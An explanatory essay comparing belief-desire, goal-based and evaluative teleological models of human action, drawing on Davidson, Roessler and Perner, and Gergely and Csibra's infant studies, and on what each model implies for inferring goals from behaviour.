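# Belief-desire, goal-based and evaluative teleological models of human action, and what each implies for inferring goals from behaviour

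## One action, three explanations

People often explain one another's actions by citing what a person wants and believes, the goal her act serves, or the facts that make the act worth doing. Philosophers of action disagree about which kind of explanation is basic, and developmental psychologists disagree about which kind children master first. The choice also matters to anyone who tries to infer a person's aims from her behaviour alone, and to engineers who want a machine to do so, because the inference requires an assumption about how aims lead to behaviour.

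A plain example comes from Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, a paper by a philosopher and a psychologist on how toddlers understand the people they help. Max takes an umbrella. Slightly reworded, the explanations they compare are these:

1. Max takes an umbrella in order to stay dry.
2. Max takes an umbrella because he wants to stay dry and believes that it will keep him dry.
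3. Max takes an umbrella because it is unpleasant to get wet and an umbrella prevents that.

On an ordinary rainy morning, all three explanations may be true, but they differ in what the speaker mentions. Someone who says "in order to stay dry" names an outcome and presents the act as a way of reaching it. She leaves out Max's state of mind and whether staying dry is worth the trouble. Someone who says that Max "wants" and "believes" describes the outcome and the means as Max sees them, and takes no stand on whether he is right about either. Her explanation would still hold if Max took a lucky charm instead of an umbrella, provided he believed the charm would keep him dry. Someone who cites the unpleasantness of getting wet mentions a fact about value and a fact about cause and effect, but not Max's mind. She is claiming that both facts are true, so she cannot explain the act this way if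 the umbrella turns out to be full of holes.

Roessler and Perner treat "in order to stay dry" as the phrase that needs analysis. One can read it as shorthand for a remark about what Max wants and believes, or about what is good for him. One can also take it at face value, as a relation between an act, an outcome and the weather. Each reading leads to a different model of action.

### Goals, desires, beliefs and reasons

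A goal, as the word is used here, is the state of affairs an act aims at, such as Max's being dry when he reaches the office. It lies in the future and may never come about. Psychologists often use the word differently. Roessler and Perner quote Michael Tomasello and his colleagues, who in 2005 defined a goal as "an internal entity that guides the person's behaviour", for example a mental representation of an open box. It is better to keep the two senses separate, because if goals are internal entities, "in order to stay dry" is by definition a claim about Max's mind, and we can no longer argue about whether it is one.

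A desire is a state of mind, in this case Max's wanting to stay dry. In a looser sense, "he wants to stay dry" just reports the goal he is pursuing. Roessler and Perner observe that a desire in this sense already follows from the fact that he is taking the umbrella in order to stay dry, so mentioning it adds nothing. Philosophers who think that desires explain actions mean something more substantial, such as what Donald Davidson called a "pro-attitude", roughly a state of being in favour of something. A belief is a state of taking something to be true, whether or not it is. Max can believe that it is raining when it isn't, though he cannot know it.

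The word "reason" is the most troublesome of these terms. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent knows of it, and it need not be decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke, where the fact that it is funny is a reason to tell it and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason to keep quiet. Most philosophers hold that normative reasons are facts. They call the consideration in light of which someone acts her motivating reason.

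Normative and motivating reasons often coincide. Alvarez (2008) imagines that she needs iron, that this is a reason for her to eat more spinach, and that she eats more spinach for that very reason. But the two can also differ. Rain gives Max a normative reason to take an umbrella even if the blinds are down and he doesn't know it is raining. A finance minister may have an excellent reason to tax sugary drinks, because the tax will reduce child obesity, and yet introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar ones. The encyclopedia's hardest case is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so (leaving aside whether infidelity could ever count in favour of murder) the reason he thinks he has does not exist. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing.

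Normative reasons can vary from one person to the next without being matters of opinion. Roessler and Perner point out that if Max were a frog, getting wet would be pleasant for him. That would be a fact about Max, like his need for iron, and an observer could know it without asking what Max thinks. But Max must be aware of such a fact before it can be his own reason for acting. Roessler and Perner therefore offer a fuller version of their value-based explanation that includes the words "as he realizes", and they then have to explain how a child with little grasp of belief could understand those words.

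### Two meanings of "teleological"

A teleological explanation accounts for something by its end or purpose. Two groups of researchers have used "teleological" for explanations that leave out beliefs and desires, but they mean different things by it.

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra use it without any reference to value. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) credits one-year-olds with a "teleological stance", which relates an action, a goal state and the constraints of the situation by assuming that actions bring about goal states by the most efficient means available. An earlier paper, *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998), illustrates this with the riddle of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" cites something that comes after the crossing, and we accept it if crossing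 is a sensible way of getting there. "It wanted to be on the other side" cites a state of the chicken that comes before the crossing. One can give the first answer without assuming that the chicken has a mind or that the far side is any better than the near one.

For Roessler and Perner, a goal explains an act because there is something good about achieving it. They link this to Aristotle's idea of a goal as "the good to be achieved". In a footnote they distinguish their view from Gergely and Csibra's. They find it unclear how a merely possible future state could explain anything, and they note that Gergely and Csibra's account gives no role to the agent's own purpose.

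From here on, "goal-based model" means Gergely and Csibra's kind of account, in which an observer explains an act by a goal state and the fact that the act is an efficient way to reach it in the circumstances, without mentioning beliefs or value. "Evaluative teleological model" means Roessler and Perner's account, in which the observer explains the act by facts that make the goal worth achieving and the act a good means to it. Perner and Roessler call this simply "teleology". In the "belief-desire model", an agent acts because she wants an outcome and believes the act will bring it about.

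In the goal-based model, a goal explains an action only if the action is an efficient way to achieve it in the circumstances. Suppose Max has a good raincoat by the door but walks three miles to fetch an umbrella. By Gergely and Csibra's standard, "to stay dry" explains this poorly, because he could have stayed dry with less effort by wearing the raincoat. Csibra and Gergely hold that belief-desire explanations rely on the same standard. In their reconstruction, an observer first works out which future state would make the behaviour reasonable in the circumstances, then credits the agent with a desire, which represents that state, and beliefs, which represent the relevant circumstances. If they are right, the goal-based model is both a component of the belief-desire model and a rival to it.

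### What produces action, how people explain it, and what an observer should assume

Each model can be used to answer three separate questions, and an argument that works for one question may not work for the others.

Something happens in Max that makes his hand move to the umbrella stand, and Davidson's proposal is about what that is. He holds that an intentional action is a bodily movement caused in the right way by a pro-attitude and a belief.

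Most of Roessler and Perner's claims are about how people ordinarily explain action. They argue that common sense looks for reasons in the world, such as rain or discomfort, and does not equate reasons with pairs of mental states. They could be right about that even if a desire and a belief caused every action.

Csibra and Gergely remark that people's beliefs mostly match reality, so an observer inferring goals from behaviour can usually leave beliefs out and reason from the facts as she sees them. This simplification doesn't require her to deny that Max has beliefs. Conversely, a community might explain every act by what made it sensible and still be bad at guessing what its more forgetful members are trying to do.

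These questions do not match the philosophers' distinction between normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. Normative reasons favour an act, motivating reasons move the agent to act, and explanatory reasons account for what she did. All three kinds come up when people talk about Othello.

### The false-belief task

The example of Max and his umbrella cannot show which model an observer is using, because Max's belief about the weather is true. Psychologists separate belief from reality with the false-belief task, which tests where a child expects someone to look for an object that was moved while she was away. Bloom and German (2000) trace the task to Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, who developed it in 1983 for preschool and school-age children. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues produced a simpler version, the Sally–Anne task, for children with autism, and it became the standard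 one.

In the best-known story, another Max, often called Mistaken Max, puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, someone moves the chocolate to a green cupboard without his knowledge. When he comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Max will look for it.

An observer using the belief-desire model predicts that Max will look in the blue cupboard, because he wants the chocolate and believes it is there. An observer using the goal-based model works from the real circumstances and predicts that he will go to the green cupboard, because that is the efficient route to the chocolate. The evaluative teleological model gives either answer, depending on whose view of the facts the observer adopts. Under pure teleology, she explains actions by the facts that give reasons for them, using only her own view of those facts. The chocolate is in the green cupboard, so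 Max has good reason to go there, and she predicts that he will. *The practical other*, a paper that develops Roessler and Perner's account, notes that children under about four tend to give this answer. Under teleology-in-perspective, the observer asks what Max would have good reason to do if the world were as he takes it to be, and predicts that he will go to the blue cupboard.

Either answer is therefore compatible with more than one model. A child who says "blue" has taken Max's perspective into account, but she may have done so either by ascribing a belief to him or by reasoning about what he ought to do within that perspective. A child who says "green" may be thinking about what is worth doing or only about what is efficient, or she may have lost track of the story. Bloom and German stress that the task is hard even for a child who understands that beliefs can be false, because she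 has to follow two characters, realise that one of them could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the chocolate was and where it is now.

We need another kind of case to distinguish the goal-based model from the evaluative one, in which the facts are clear to everyone and the goal looks worthless. Suppose Max walks out into a downpour and stands under a broken gutter. An observer who cares only about efficiency can take getting soaked as his goal without explaining it further. An observer who explains acts by their worth has to find something good about getting soaked, such as relief on a hot day, and if she finds nothing, she won't understand why Max did it.

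### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In most accounts of how an observer could infer a person's goal, she considers several hypotheses about what the person is after. She estimates how likely the behaviour would be if each hypothesis were true, and weights that estimate by how plausible the hypothesis was before she saw the behaviour. This is Bayesian inference. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring from behaviour a numerical score that represents what an agent is trying to obtain, often takes this form.

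A made-up case shows how the two considerations combine. Suppose that Max has a borrowed umbrella to return on ten out of a hundred cloudless mornings, and that he always carries it on those days. On the other ninety, he takes an umbrella as a precaution one time in ten, which makes nine days. He therefore carries an umbrella on nineteen of the hundred mornings, and on ten of those he is returning it. For an observer who sees him with an umbrella under a clear sky, the chance that he is returning it rises from one in ten to slightly better than even. If Max always takes an umbrella on wet mornings, she learns nothing about the errand from seeing him with one then, and the odds stay the same.

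How likely an act is under a given goal depends largely on whether it would be a good way to achieve that goal. Schachner and Carey (2013) note that when movements are an inefficient means to a possible goal, the inefficiency is evidence against that goal. For example, if Max carries his umbrella closed through heavy rain, "to stay dry" is a poor guess at his goal.

The models differ in which hypotheses the observer can consider. In the goal-based model, she considers different goals but takes the circumstances as they actually are. She can also infer the action or the circumstances. Gergely argues in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* that one-year-olds can infer any one of goal, action and constraints from the other two, much as someone indoors who sees umbrellas going by infers that it is raining.

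In the belief-desire model, each hypothesis combines a desire with a belief, and more combinations will fit the same action. Suppose Max leaves home in the rain without an umbrella. He may not mind getting wet, or he may mind very much but not have noticed the rain. Either explanation would make his action quite likely, so the observer has to rely on what she already thought of him, or wait to see whether he turns back on the doorstep.

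Roessler and Perner's model can be translated into probabilistic terms, although it is not itself a theory of probability. The observer's value judgements then help determine the prior probability of each goal, and a goal she sees no reason to pursue starts at or near zero. An observer who reasons by pure teleology would have expected Max to take the umbrella, since rain is unpleasant and he owns one. She can make sense of his leaving without it only if some further fact gives him a reason to, for instance that getting wet is good for him, as it would be for a frog. To consider that he may not have noticed the rain, she has to take his perspective.

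## The belief-desire model and its critics

Most later writers on the belief-desire model defend or attack the version in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Davidson's 1963 paper, reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). At the time, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, gives the example of Gilbert, who knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude. On the older view, citing his decision explains his kneeling without naming a cause of it. Davidson did more than anyone else to overturn that view, and it is now often taken to be obvious that reasons can be causes.

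### Davidson's argument

Davidson asks how an agent's reason for an action relates to that action. He calls explanations that give the agent's reason "rationalizations", without the word's usual suggestion that the agent made up an excuse afterwards.

Davidson's first premise is that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a pro-attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He calls the pair her "primary reason". Pro-attitudes include desires, moral principles, tastes and passing fancies, and they need not be judgements that anything is worth doing. Davidson writes that a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never think it worthwhile, even when he gives in.

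The second premise is that this pair makes the action seem worth doing, but only under some descriptions of it. Suppose a man comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler he knows nothing about. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. Wanting to turn on the light explains why the man flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, although the two were the same event. An observer in the garden who sees the prowler run off has therefore seen a result of the action but may not know its aim.

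The third premise adds that the primary reason causes the action. Davidson argues for it using cases where a person has more than one reason to act. Suppose you are poisoning Charles, and you want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. Each desire, combined with the belief that poison will satisfy it, shows something about the act that appeals to you. But you may be acting on only one of them, and you may even be wrong about which. If a reason explained an act merely by fitting it, both reasons would explain this one equally well. Something must distinguish the reason you acted on from the one you merely had, and Davidson proposes that the first caused the act.

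Davidson admits that his case for treating reasons as causes rests partly on the lack of an alternative. Stuart Hampshire had called the connection between reasons and actions "altogether mysterious", and Davidson thinks causation is the only candidate that looks likely to explain it. Other philosophers had said that a reason explains an act by placing it in a wider pattern, as when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn. Davidson agrees that this tells us something, but not which reason the driver acted on. The driver could know that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is how to do it, yet raise it for some other reason.

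The causal account also has to allow for people who act on the weaker of two desires. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, discusses a writer who could write a book for personal satisfaction or for a fragment of immortality. Even if his desire for immortality is stronger, he may write purely for the satisfaction. Sinhababu explains this by a further desire about which desire should move him, which prevents the stronger desire from doing so. When nothing interferes, both desires may cause the act, and then both are his reasons, as when someone drinks whiskey for the taste and to get drunk.

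Davidson's opponents raised several objections to calling reasons causes. One was that desires and beliefs are states, whereas causes are events. Davidson replies that we often cite states as causes, for example when a bridge collapses because of a structural defect, and that there is usually an associated event as well, such as a driver noticing his turn coming up. Another objection was that causes must be logically independent of their effects, while wanting to turn on a light seems logically connected to turning it on. Davidson answers that logical connections hold between descriptions of events rather than between the events themselves. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but the fire still had a cause.

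Philosophers still dispute whether causation is the only candidate. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, accepts the causal theory but thinks that Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon have met Davidson's challenge without appealing to causes. Ginet, for instance, distinguishes the operative reason by what the agent intends her action to achieve as she performs it. Capraru therefore defends the causal theory on different grounds. It easily explains why people often do what they have reason to do, which would look like an enormous coincidence if reasons didn't cause actions. Unlike Davidson's argument, this one doesn't depend on ruling out every rival account of the word "because". However, it bears only on what produces action and leaves open what people mean when they explain it.

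### Why a motive needs a desire

Davidson relies mainly on examples to show that a reason includes a pro-attitude. A man who leaves a party out of claustrophobia, for instance, wants to get away from what he fears. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, argues more generally, starting from what a motive is. He defends the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, which holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act and that a desire must always play a part.

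Smith's argument turns on "direction of fit", an idea he takes from Elizabeth Anscombe. She imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match his basket, he has bought the wrong things. If the detective's list doesn't match, the detective should correct his list. Beliefs resemble the detective's list, because a mismatch with the world is a ground for changing the belief. Desires resemble the shopper's, because a mismatch is a ground for changing the world. Smith then reasons as follows:

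1. To have a motive is to be in a state of mind that embodies having a goal.
2. Someone who has a goal, and finds that the world does not match it, has a ground for changing the world.
3. Beliefs have the opposite direction of fit, so no belief can embody having a goal.
4. Desires are the only states with the right direction of fit, so every motive includes a desire.

Thomas Nagel objected that some desires come from reasoning. For example, Max might learn that his friend has no umbrella, see that she will get soaked, and so come to want to take her one. On Nagel's view, Max's belief could motivate that desire without any earlier desire. Smith replies that the belief may rationally explain the desire without being a motive for it, much as two beliefs may lead someone to a third. Smith can therefore accept that reasoning produces new desires and still hold that no one acts without a desire.

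The model's weak point is the idea of direction of fit. In 1994 Smith explained it by what beliefs and desires tend to do. Max's belief that he is dry tends to disappear when he perceives that he is wet, while his desire to be dry tends to persist and to dispose him to get dry. Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, defends the belief-desire model but finds exceptions to Smith's account. Hume had already noticed that the absence of a thing sometimes weakens our desire for it. Some desires, such as the desire to stay in a pleasant state, also persist while we perceive that we have what we want. David Sobel and David Copp add the case of a basketball fan whose desire behaves like a belief by Smith's test, because he stops wanting his team to win as soon as it falls behind.

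Given these exceptions, Smith's direction-of-fit argument shows only that if Max takes an umbrella in order to stay dry, he wants to stay dry in the loose sense that Roessler and Perner also accept. It doesn't show that there is always a desire that exists apart from the act and helps to cause it, as Davidson's account requires.

### The climber and the wild pigs

Davidson himself raised the best-known difficulty for the causal theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so badly that his grip slackens and the other man falls. They would have made sense of letting go, and they caused him to let go, yet he didn't do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

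In another of Davidson's examples, which he credits to Daniel Bennett, the causal chain departs from the agent's plan after he has acted. A man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong had suggested that the outcome must come about roughly as the agent reasoned it would. This condition excludes the pig case, since the killer was relying on a bullet. It helps less with the climber, who had not planned to become nervous but whose hand did exactly what he believed would free him. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to rationalize it.

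How much the climber case damages the theory depends on whether the theory is meant to give sufficient conditions for acting intentionally or only necessary ones. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, points out that the 1963 paper gives only necessary conditions. The case shows that a fitting desire and belief can cause a movement that is not intentional, but it does not show that someone can act intentionally without such a cause.

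Speaks describes two ways of going further. The more modest one compares action with perception. To see a vase, one must have an experience that the vase causes in the right way, and it is up to scientists to find out what that way is. Philosophers might likewise leave the route from desire to action to scientists, although Speaks asks whether Davidson's "because" would then be any clearer than his opponents'. The more ambitious one treats simple bodily movements separately from what we do by making them. A simple movement counts as intentional if the agent's attitudes continue to guide it, and a more distant result counts if it comes about according to plan.

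The better reply is that an agent keeps guiding an intentional action while performing it. A climber who lets go on purpose will open his fingers further if the rope catches, and will stop if he changes his mind, whereas the nervous climber's fingers slip whatever he decides. An observer cannot tell the two men apart by their desires or by the result, but could do so by seeing how each responds when something interferes.

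### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn raised a different problem by imagining a man in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man sees nothing good about a radio being on. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and silence doesn't bother him. Quinn argued that this state doesn't give the man even a weak reason to turn on radios, and doesn't make his behaviour intelligible as action for a reason. If desires were only dispositions to act, they could not provide reasons or make behaviour intelligible in this way either.

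The case is awkward for Smith because the man's state meets Smith's 1994 test for a desire: it persists when the man perceives that a radio is off, and it disposes him to turn the radio on. It is awkward for Davidson because he thinks a primary reason should show that, from the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for the action. For the radio man, there doesn't seem to be anything.

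A defender could answer that the man's state lacks too many features of desire to count as one. Sinhababu notes that desires also direct our attention, drive our reasoning about means, and grow stronger when we vividly imagine what we want. If the man's thoughts kept returning to silent radios and he lay awake planning how to reach the one next door, he would seem to have a craving, like the man with the paint. But this would make him more recognizable without revealing what he sees in turning radios on.

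Another answer is to build the missing element into desire. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, contrast the widespread view that a desire is a state of being motivated with an older view that to desire something is to see it as good in some way. The older view goes back at least to Aristotle. It implies that the radio man has no desire to turn on radios, so he is not a counterexample to the belief-desire model. The drawback is that the model now relies on value, though this is value as the agent sees it, whereas Perner and Roessler look for value in the facts.

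The best reply is probably to separate explaining what someone does from showing that it makes sense. The radio man's disposition explains his behaviour, and an observer who knew of it could predict what he would do in a shop full of radios. She could also work out his goal from a few visits, but she could not find anything that recommends the goal to him. A causal theorist can accept this, but must then give up the claim that a desire and a belief always show what counted in favour of the act.

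### Plans and intentions

Michael Bratman argues that the belief-desire model leaves out intention, which he holds is a state in its own right. In the summary that Sinhababu quotes, intentions control conduct, have inertia, and serve as inputs into further practical reasoning. An ordinary desire need not do any of this. For example, Max decides on Monday to walk to a concert on Thursday, although he would be just as happy to take the bus. He does not reconsider each morning, and on Wednesday he buys an umbrella because he is going to walk. He can want both to walk and to take the bus that evening, but he can't sensibly intend to do both.

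Davidson himself came to see the problem. In 1963 he thought that a phrase such as "the intention with which James went to church" did not refer to any state, and only redescribed James's action in terms of his reasons. Later he considered a man who intends to build a squirrel house but never does anything about it. The man has an intention, but there is no action to redescribe. Davidson concluded that intending was the basic notion and that he had been wrong to expect it to be simple.

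Sinhababu gives the most detailed defence of the older view. He says that someone intends an outcome if she desires it, believes some situation will arise in which a certain behaviour would make it more likely, and would start that behaviour without further practical reasoning once she believed the situation had arisen. She needn't think she is likely to succeed. A basketball player who shoots from beyond halfcourt just before time runs out intends the ball to go in, though he knows such shots rarely go in.

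Sinhababu calls the strength of the push towards acting "motivational force". It equals the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the agent expects the act to raise the chance of satisfying it. To take invented numbers, if Max's desire to stay dry has a strength of 10 and he thinks an umbrella will raise his chance of staying dry from 20 to 90 per cent, the force is 10 × 0.7, or 7. A desire of strength 14 and an expected gain of 50 percentage points would produce the same force.

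This account explains reasoning about means well, since someone locked out of his house thinks about the windows because he wants to get in. It has more difficulty with inertia. Max's desire to walk was no stronger than his desire to take the bus, so the strength of either desire can't by itself explain why he treats the matter as settled. A defender can add a desire to stick to decisions, or point out that his attention has moved on to umbrellas. Petersson, more generally, treats intentions either as reducible to beliefs and desires or as factors that happen to matter in some cases but aren't a third essential element of motivation.

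Sinhababu claims only to describe how human intentions work, and grants that we could build artificial intelligences whose intentions are not made of beliefs and desires. Even with people, an observer would often do better to treat a plan as a state separate from beliefs and desires. If she sees Max buy an umbrella on a dry Wednesday, she would learn more from knowing his decision about Thursday than from a list of everything he wants.

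### Do people act for facts or for states of mind?

If someone asks Max why he is taking an umbrella, he will probably say "It's raining" rather than "I believe that it's raining", unless he has doubts. Jonathan Dancy, Maria Alvarez and Joseph Raz take such answers seriously and hold that the reasons for which people act are not their own mental states. When Max decides whether to take the umbrella, he considers the weather rather than his beliefs about it.

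Dancy also argues from the fact that people sometimes do what they have good reason to do, and do it for that reason. The good reason to take an umbrella is a fact, such as that it is raining. If the reasons people act for were always desires and beliefs, nobody could act for a reason of this kind. Beliefs can be reasons, but only in unusual cases. If Max keeps believing that it is raining under a clear sky, his having that belief is a reason to see a doctor, but it is not what he has in mind when he reaches for the umbrella.

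Davidson partly agrees. He says "It will soothe your nerves" explains why he pours someone a drink as well as "I want to do something to soothe your nerves" does, and explains it better if true, because it then also justifies pouring the drink. But he thinks the remark explains the action only because it implies something about his attitudes. Your stepping on his toes explains why he steps on yours only if he believes you did it, while "the belief alone, true or false, explains my action".

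The point about false belief is the main reply to Dancy, Alvarez and Raz. Suppose a neighbour's sprinkler is hitting the window, and Max takes the sound for rain and picks up his umbrella. There is no rain for him to act on, yet we easily understand why he does this. Things seem to him just as they would if it were raining. If his belief explains his action in this case, it is natural to conclude that it also explains his action when it really is raining.

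Dancy responds that Max's reason was that it was raining, even though it wasn't, because people can act for reasons that turn out to be false. This fits how Max himself saw his reason, but it means that "his reason was that it was raining" can be true on a dry day, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Alvarez says instead that Max had only an apparent reason. On her view, the fact that he believed it was raining explains why he took the umbrella but was not his reason for taking it, just as Othello's reason for killing Desdemona was not that he believed she was unfaithful.

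Some of the disagreement is about words. Smith reserves "motive" for a state of mind that embodies a goal, so he can say that Max's motive was a desire to stay dry and let Dancy say that Max's reason was the rain. The remaining dispute is over whether a fact can itself help explain an action when the agent is right about that fact.

Jennifer Hornsby and Johannes Roessler think that a fact can itself be a person's reason for acting. Their account is disjunctive, meaning that it explains acting on knowledge and acting on mere belief differently. If Max takes an umbrella, either he knows that it is raining and takes it because it is, or he merely believes that it is raining and takes it because of that belief. Knowing, seeing and realizing connect a person to a fact, so in the first case the rain itself can be his reason. *The practical other* adds that the second kind of explanation depends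 on the first. We understand how a false belief could lead Max to take an umbrella because we see that he would have had a good reason to take it if the belief had been true and he had known it.

True belief isn't enough for the first case. Imagine a neighbour who wants Max to carry an umbrella needlessly and tells him it is raining, and that by chance it is. Max's belief is true and explains what he does, but he isn't responding to the rain, because he would have picked up the umbrella even under a clear sky.

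A causal theorist can reply that Max's hand moves in the same way whether he knows, guesses or has been fooled, so the belief must be the nearest cause each time. This reply is strong as an account of what produces the movement, but weaker against Hornsby and Roessler as an account of ordinary explanation. People say "because it's raining" when they think Max is right and "because he thinks it's raining" when they think he is wrong.

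### A causal law or a reason

Developmental psychologists who adopt the belief-desire model often mean something different by it than Davidson does. Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff hold that children and adults explain behaviour with a theory in which beliefs and desires are unobserved causes. *The practical other* quotes the theory's central principle, which is that an agent who wants an event and believes that some action will cause it will perform that action. Gopnik and Meltzoff call this the "practical syllogism". *The practical other* objects to the name because a practical syllogism, in the Aristotelian tradition, is reasoning about what to do. Gopnik and Meltzoff's principle is a generalization about what people do, of the same type as a generalization about how inanimate objects behave. Someone could use it to predict what Max will do without seeing any point in staying dry.

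Davidson also thinks that desires and beliefs are causes, but he denies that such generalizations are laws or that anyone could refine them into laws. A reason that looks decisive afterwards was often one consideration among many at the time. We can know that a rock broke a window without being able to predict which blows will break which windows, and we can likewise know that a desire caused an act without having a law about that desire. Paul Churchland proposed a law with many more conditions, including that the agent knows how to act and has no overriding desire. Davidson replied that someone could meet all of them and still fail to put the desire and the belief together.

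Reading the principle as a standard of good reasoning does not remove the difficulty. Smith suggests that anyone who wants an end and believes a certain act would achieve it ought to want to perform the act. He then notes that he wants money and believes he could get it by killing his wife and collecting the insurance. He is not irrational for having no desire to kill her, because his other desires rule out killing her, and the principle has to take account of them.

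The two readings differ on a case in which Max wants to stay dry, believes that an umbrella would keep him dry, and walks out without one. For Gopnik and Meltzoff, he is an exception to a generalization, and an observer should look for another cause, such as a stronger desire or a distraction. On the rationalizing reading, he may simply have failed to do what his own attitudes gave him reason to do, and the standard still applies to him. To predict what Max will do from that standard, an observer must also assume that he usually meets it.

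## The goal-based model and the infant studies behind it

An observer who predicts what Max will do from his beliefs and desires must assume that he usually acts as they give him reason to. In the goal-based model, she makes a similar assumption but applies it to the scene in front of her instead of his beliefs and desires. She expects him to reach his goal without wasting effort. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra developed the model to explain why infants of about a year old seem to expect this even of cartoon shapes.

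### An action, a goal and the circumstances

Gergely credits one-year-olds with a "teleological stance", which links action, goal state and circumstances through the assumption that agents act efficiently. Csibra and Gergely call this assumption the "principle of rational action". Under this principle, a goal state explains an action if, and only if, the observer sees the action as the most justifiable way of reaching that state that the circumstances allow. They later also speak of a principle of efficiency. *Teleological understanding of actions* describes acting rationally as acting efficiently in the world as one's beliefs describe it. An observer who leaves beliefs out can expect only that people will act efficiently in the world as it is.

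An observer can use the principle to test a proposed explanation of an action, and also to infer the action, the goal or the physical constraints when she knows the other two. Suppose Max is walking to a bus shelter and a deep puddle lies across the path. If she knows where he is going and sees the puddle, she can predict that he will step onto the grass. If she sees him go round the puddle and turn back towards the shelter, she can infer his goal before he arrives, since he would be taking a poor route to anywhere else nearby. If a hedge hides the ground, but she knows he is going to the shelter and sees him swing out and back, she can infer that something is in the way.

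She could make some of these guesses without the principle. She may have watched people walk to the shelter every morning, or she may know from her own experience how to get round a puddle. Csibra and Gergely accept that infants use both kinds of information. Neither would help much with an unfamiliar agent doing something new, so a cartoon shape that behaves oddly makes a good test.

### The jumping circle

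In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) showed infants a short cartoon in which a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. They repeated it until the infants lost interest, a procedure called habituation. Then they removed the rectangle and showed two new cartoons, one in which the small circle made the same jump over empty space and another in which it went straight to the large circle.

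Infants tend to look longer at things that are new or unexpected. An infant who had noticed only how the small circle moved should have looked longer at the straight line, because she had already seen the jump many times. Instead, the infants looked longer at the jump, and the straight line did not revive their interest. Gergely proposes that they had understood the jump as a means of reaching the large circle, and expected the small circle to take the direct route once it was open.

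A control group saw the rectangle standing behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing, but the circle still jumped. These infants later looked equally long at the two test films. Both groups had become used to the jump, so familiarity cannot explain why only one group found it surprising. Csibra and Gergely report the same expectation at nine months, and in their later chapter they trace it back to at least six months.

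*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. A "Helper" removed an obstacle from the path of a "Helpee", who then went straight to an object or made a needless detour. Twenty-four 12-month-old infants looked longer at the detour. The Bayes factor was 323.59, meaning the data were over 300 times more probable if infants look longer at inefficient action than if they do not. But in a companion experiment with the same introductory films, infants of this age gave no sign of understanding that the Helper aimed to make things easier for the Helpee. Infants can evidently expect an agent to take a short route without understanding why someone would shorten another agent's route.

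Gergely also describes experiments in which infants had to infer a goal or an obstacle. In one, a large ball followed a small ball, which slipped through a gap too narrow for the large one. The large ball went round, and both left the screen. The infants were then shown the small ball stopping and the large one either turning to touch it or rolling past. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when it rolled past, as if they had thought the large ball was chasing the small one. In another laboratory, Wagner and Carey (2005) also concluded, in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, that infants can work out the rational ending of a goal-directed movement. In the obstacle experiment, a screen covered the middle of the scene while the small circle jumped on its way to the large one. When the screen lifted, infants looked longer if there was nothing behind it to jump over.

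The psychologist Paul Harris suggested to Gergely that infants might simply expect things to take the shortest path. Csibra and Gergely reply that a path can be the shortest only to a particular end point, so an infant with this expectation has already picked one out. They also tested the suggestion by showing infants a rectangle that had to pass through a gap in a wall to reach a circle. The gap was sometimes wide and sometimes so narrow that the rectangle had to squeeze through. Later the wall had two gaps, a narrow one on the direct route and a wide one further down. Infants who had seen the rectangle squeeze only when there was no other way looked longer when it squeezed through the narrow gap than when it took the longer, easier route.

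The control group's result is harder to explain. For these infants the top of the wall was missing from the start, so the rectangle could have gone round, yet it always took the direct route, even when it had to squeeze. They later looked longer at the easy detour, and the difference between the groups was statistically reliable (F(1, 38) = 8.35, p < .01). Gergely suggests that they had credited the rectangle with a habit of squeezing or taking the shortest way, or had assumed it had a good reason that they had missed. Either is possible, but the infants in the 1995 control group had also watched an agent waste effort for no visible reason, and they formed no expectation. We cannot predict from the principle which of these responses infants will have when an agent behaves inefficiently.

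Judging efficiency also requires some knowledge of how much effort an action takes for a particular agent. Csibra and Gergely think that infants estimate effort from simple cues, such as the length of a path or the number of steps in a sequence, and gradually learn what bodies can do. Until they learn this, infants may expect a person to perform a physically impossible movement if it looks like the quickest way to the goal.

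### Reaching for an object or a place

A person may be able to reach either of two toys equally easily, so the efficiency of her reach doesn't show which toy is her goal. In a 1998 study of this case by Amanda Woodward, infants watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two toys. The toys then switched places, and the hand took either a new path to the same toy or the old path to the other toy. According to *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), infants of six and nine months looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy. They seem to have linked the reach to an object rather than to a place.

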